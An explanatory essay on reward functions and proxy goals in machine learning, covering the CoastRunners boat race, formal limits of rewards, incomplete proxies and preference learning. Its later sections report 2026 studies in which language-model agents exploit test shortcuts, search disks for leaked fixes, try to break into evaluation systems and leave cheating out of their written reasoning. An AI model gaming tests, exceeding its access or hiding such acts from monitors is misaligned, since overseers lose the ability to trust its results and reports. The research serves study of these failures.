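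The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize. Its rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) require a complete solution to the problem as the official description defines it, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a two-year wait after publication. Under these rules, the open question about unforced fluids should not prevent an award. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), issued three days after OpenAI's, welcomed the news that the problem "has apparently been settled" and called the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". Its latest statement, the *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, still refers to "claims" and adds that the rules rest on both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

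Fefferman could have made C and D the exact opposites of A and B by setting the force to zero in all four. Proving either answer would then have settled the question that Silvestre considers most important. But proving breakdown would have been harder, and OpenAI's theorem would not have qualified for the prize. Treating forced and unforced breakdown as equally good answers assumed that mathematicians would be satisfied with either. Nobody had to examine that assumption for 26 years, because nobody could prove any of the four statements.

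## Reward functions and tests that stand for goals in machine learning

The Navier–Stokes prize let solvers prove whichever of four statements was easiest. Training a program with rewards similarly leaves open many ways to succeed, far more than four, because it favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the author of the score did not foresee.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. A reward function, R(s, a), gives a number for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to make the average value of this total as large as possible:

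R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Developers also use rewards to train language models to program, rewarding code that passes a set of tests.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

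In the terms used for the Warsaw landing, the requirement was to finish the race quickly and the specification was to maximise points. The domain assumption was that the policy with the most points would also finish quickly. Most human players try to finish, so the assumption may have looked safe for them, but the researchers needed it to hold for every policy that training might find.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target. The law concerns the damage done by optimising a proxy objective, which is in addition to any faults the proxy already had. Medical costs, for example, were a faulty proxy for medical need even before anyone optimised them.

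Google DeepMind (2020) classes the boat's targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping is useful because an agent that begins by steering at random might never reach the finish, and would then have nothing to learn from if the only reward came there. But shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains points for reaching a better position and loses the same points for leaving it. With potential-based shaping, a full circle in the lagoon would have earned nothing.

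### Goals that no reward can express

The boat race could have used a better reward, but some goals have no suitable reward at all. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, by contrast, holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when the reward hypothesis is true. Preferences between possible histories have to satisfy five axioms. Four are standard in expected utility theory, including continuity, which people's preferences do not really meet. The fifth, which concerns time, implies that if one future is better than another, adding the same first step to both may shrink the difference but cannot reverse it.

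Ordinary goals can violate this assumption. The following example adapts one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A cleaning robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and on each visit it either vacuums or mops. Its owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which is which. Let kV and kM be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the kitchen, and hV and hM the rewards for the hall.

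| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum kitchen, mop hall | Yes | kV + hM |
| Mop kitchen, vacuum hall | Yes | kM + hV |
| Vacuum both | No | kV + hV |
| Mop both | No | kM + hM |

The rewards for the two acceptable policies add up to kV + kM + hV + hM, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it scales both of the hall's rewards by the same factor. The goal breaks the fifth axiom because mopping the hall is better than vacuuming it if the kitchen was vacuumed, but worse if the kitchen was mopped.

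The owner can get around this in two ways. One is to pick an arrangement, such as vacuuming the kitchen, and reward only that. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any single fixed policy, some reward makes it optimal, so this always works, but it adds a preference that the owner never had. The other is to include the robot's last job in the state and give one point for each change of job. The impossibility therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state. Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on the whole history partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

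Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward or shows that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment. A goal that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may also have no single reward that works in both.

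Skalse and Abate identify three broad kinds of goal that rewards mostly cannot express:

- **Several objectives.** A single reward can represent only a fixed weighted sum of them. It cannot represent "do as well as possible on whichever of speed and safety is worse", except in special cases.
- **Caution about risk.** Someone may prefer a certain total of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. No change to the step-by-step rewards produces this caution in general, because whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already earned.
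- **Keeping options open.** "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do. A designer who knows the environment can penalise every state with no way back, but no one reward does this in every environment.

These results use a strict standard, since the reward must rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one first. Skalse and Abate defend this standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. A reward that ranks policies almost correctly might still be good enough, but Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by using one.

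### When a reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a different failure, in which the reward covers only some of what people value. In the paper's model, the world has several valued attributes, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot keeps raising its score on a proxy that leaves out at least one of these attributes.

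Suppose a farmer values the harvest, x, and the fertility of the soil, y. Both are measured from a baseline, so they can be negative. The land can support any combination with x + y ≤ 4, and the farmer's utility is:

U = 10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

Each extra unit of either good is worth half as much as the one before. A robot manages the farm, and its reward is x alone.

| Harvest | Fertility | Farmer's utility |
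| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 9.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.00 |

At first the robot makes the farmer better off, because the harvest was too small. After the third row, the robot's reward keeps rising while the farmer's utility falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about this pattern. The first is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This is because the robot could still raise its reward if any fertility were left to trade for harvest.

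The second theorem says when the result can be arbitrarily bad. Name any level of utility, however low, and optimising the proxy eventually takes utility to that level or below it, provided that:

- utility and the use of resources both rise continuously with every attribute;
- the proxy rises continuously with every attribute it includes;
- the robot pushes the proxy as high as it can go;
- the possible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable;
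- the minimum for at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Diminishing returns, like those on the farm, are a typical way to meet the fourth condition. The fifth is the easiest to overlook. If fertility could not fall below 1, the robot would stop at a utility of 9.38, still better than where it started. An incomplete reward can therefore be useful when something else, such as a law on soil quality, protects what the reward omits. It would also be useful if the robot stopped early. The theorem does not show that every incomplete reward is harmful, although people sometimes cite Goodhart's law as if it showed this.

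Designers are more likely to omit attributes that are hard to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so designers are likely to leave well-being out. In their simulation, optimizing a proxy made from any two of these attributes eventually left total utility lower than at the start.

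They suggest preventing the robot from changing the omitted attributes, or letting people revise the reward as the world changes. With revision, the farm's owner would reward the harvest until it reached 2 and then stop. Their proof that revision works assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also assumes that people know which attributes currently matter most, including those missing from the reward, so an owner who had forgotten about soil would not know when to stop.

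### Rewards by trial and error

In practice, people mostly write a reward, watch what the agent does, and adjust the reward. Bradley Knox and colleagues reviewed published rewards for automated driving in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). All eight research teams that answered their question had used trial and error to design their rewards. Nine of the ten papers they examined closely did not fully specify the learning problem, so readers could not work out exactly what the car was supposed to maximise.

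The numbers in a driving reward function imply decisions about risk that are easy to miss. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 1,000 for a crash. A car that crashes every 2,000 kilometres still gains 1,000 points per crash overall, so it scores better than a parked car. Few people would accept that crash rate, but the penalty looks severe unless they notice that 1,000 kilometres of driving offsets it.

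In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Serena Booth and colleagues (2023) used computer experiments to show that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm, so that it works well with that algorithm and poorly with another. They then observed experts designing rewards and found the same problem. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in a given state, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. For example, a designer who thinks hitting a target is good might give points for it without considering what happens if the agent keeps hitting targets forever.

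*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much damage a reward function can do when it rewards a means to a goal as well as the goal itself. In its example, an agent receives M points for reaching the goal but must then wait a very long time before it can reach it again. The faulty reward function also gives M/20 points for every step the agent spends at a place that is useful only as a means to the goal. If M is 1,000 and the wait is 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 1 point a step and staying at that place earns 50, so the best policy under this reward is never to pursue the goal. A designer who checked the reward function only for omissions would not find this fault, because it is an addition.

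Adjusting a reward until the agent behaves well guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Choosing difficult test cases may not be enough to expose a faulty reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an automated car with a faulty driving reward crashed on an almost empty road with two other vehicles, a case that a standard measure of difficulty had rated as easy.

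### Language models that pass tests without doing the task

Tests are a convenient reward for programming because a computer can run them without human judgement. Several 2026 studies examined whether language models do the intended work or find another way to pass the tests. These studies count different things, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly warns against combining such figures into one rate.

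*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on small data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut. One task resembles predicting a household's electricity use from 50 measurements. The same households appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a household's earlier figures instead of learning how the measurements relate to use. This raises the public score but doesn't help on a hidden test with new households. The prompt asked for a good score in every run, and in half of the runs it also prohibited such shortcuts. Two language models then judged whether each final solution relied on a shortcut.

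| Agent | Asked only for a good score | Also told to avoid shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt is partly at fault. The prompt's stated goal was the highest public score, and an agent that looked up the answers achieved it. The behaviour in the second column is harder to excuse because the rule named the shortcuts. In runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of it at least 88% of the time. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs.

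*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on 20 hard programming tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. The study blocked the internet and deleted every later version of the code, so there was no official fix to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, mainly on the hardest tasks. The search typically began after an honest attempt had stalled, and moved from the project's recorded history to the version-control system's internal storage and then to the rest of the disk.

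Gui's most serious category includes listing the packages installed on the computer. Programmers often do this for ordinary reasons, so the count depends on a judgement about the model's purpose. Gui attributes the habit to earlier training in environments that leaked the answers, which is plausible but can't be established by observing finished models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides a little more evidence. Its exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a related model, DeepSeek-V3, had a rate of 0.6%. This compares only two models, but the difference is what one would expect if rewards taught the behaviour.

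Cheating can also make a model's abilities impossible to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a figure of about 11.3 hours (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

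The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task made impossible by a configuration error, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. When researchers asked models about such actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal cheating either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, but AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating.

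AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and some newer models do better than their predecessors. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, gives cheating rates on programming problems that are impossible to solve honestly. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when told not to, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, and reports rates of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

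The improvement is large, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes any remaining cheating harder to detect.

### Rewards as evidence of intent

One repair is to stop taking the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. With ∝ meaning "is proportional to", the reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

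P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on paths and grass, and the robot later meets ice. Crossing ice might be something that should carry no penalty or a penalty of 100 points. The designer would have written the same reward in either case because training included no ice, so the written reward provides no evidence about the right penalty. If the robot started with a 10% probability that the penalty is 100 points, crossing has an expected penalty of 10, and a detour with a penalty of 3 is better. A robot that took the reward literally would treat the missing penalty as zero and cross.

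This method treats the value of anything the designer left out as uncertain, which is usually more accurate than taking the written reward literally. But it assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in training. That assumption failed in CoastRunners, where the score rewarded bad behaviour on the same course where the agent learned. The method also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the robot can tell ice from path. A robot that uses it may also avoid many new things that are harmless.

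Later researchers tried to get more evidence from the designer. In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the designer picks the reward they prefer from several options, and the program selects the most informative questions to present. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that infers a common reward from separate ones people write for each environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* describes a search for environments where the current reward might fail, which found the almost empty road.

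### Human judgements and written principles

Another repair is to have people compare examples of behaviour and to fit a reward to their answers. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the total reward the fitted function gives. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. This seems right, since anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing.

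Skalse and Abate point out that most of these methods fit a step-by-step reward, and so assume that people's preferences have that form. If they do not, the fitted reward can lose all the information in a person's answers. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot compares each acceptable policy with each unacceptable one and always answers correctly. The best-fitting reward without memory still gives all four policies the same score.

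People's answers can also be wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that stated preferences may not reflect what a person believes. A judge who sees only test results may prefer a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. People may also approve of a step because it usually leads to something good, and a reward fitted to their answers would then treat the means as an end.

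Developers can instead write down principles in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how its models should behave. Words can express goals that a sum of rewards cannot, such as "vacuum one room and mop the other" or "keep a way back". This approach assumes that the model interprets the words as the developers meant them, and that training makes it act on that interpretation. Training a model on principles by reinforcement learning still requires scoring how well each answer follows them, so the grader becomes a new proxy.

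The evidence on plain instructions is mixed. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule against shortcuts lowered the average shortcut rate by only about 6 points, although it lowered GPT-5.4's by 24. When AISI questioned models, some gave answers that acknowledged what they had done but described it as allowed. This may have been a genuine misunderstanding, and if so, the rules left some cases unclear, as a ban on vehicles in a park does.

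### Checking and searching

Like a specification, a reward stands for a requirement, depends on assumptions about the world and can be too weak. Programmers normally try to write a good program, so a gap in the specification matters only if they also make a mistake there, as in the verified systems. Training, however, searches through many policies and keeps those that score best, so it favors policies that exploit a gap in the reward whenever they score higher than policies that do the task.

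Suppose one in 1,000 possible policies exploits a gap between the reward and the goal, and scores higher than any policy that does not. A designer who picks a policy without regard to the gap has a 0.1% chance of picking one that exploits it. A search that tries 10,000 policies at random and keeps the best-scoring one will almost certainly select one that exploits it. A designer can therefore tolerate a rare fault much more easily in a specification than in a reward. More thorough training makes the problem worse, but more thorough checking of a program written in good faith does not.

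The difference disappears when developers reward a language model for writing programs that pass verification, because the specification then serves as the reward. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. No programmer who wanted a sorted list would write that program, but training could well favour it because it is about the easiest to prove correct.
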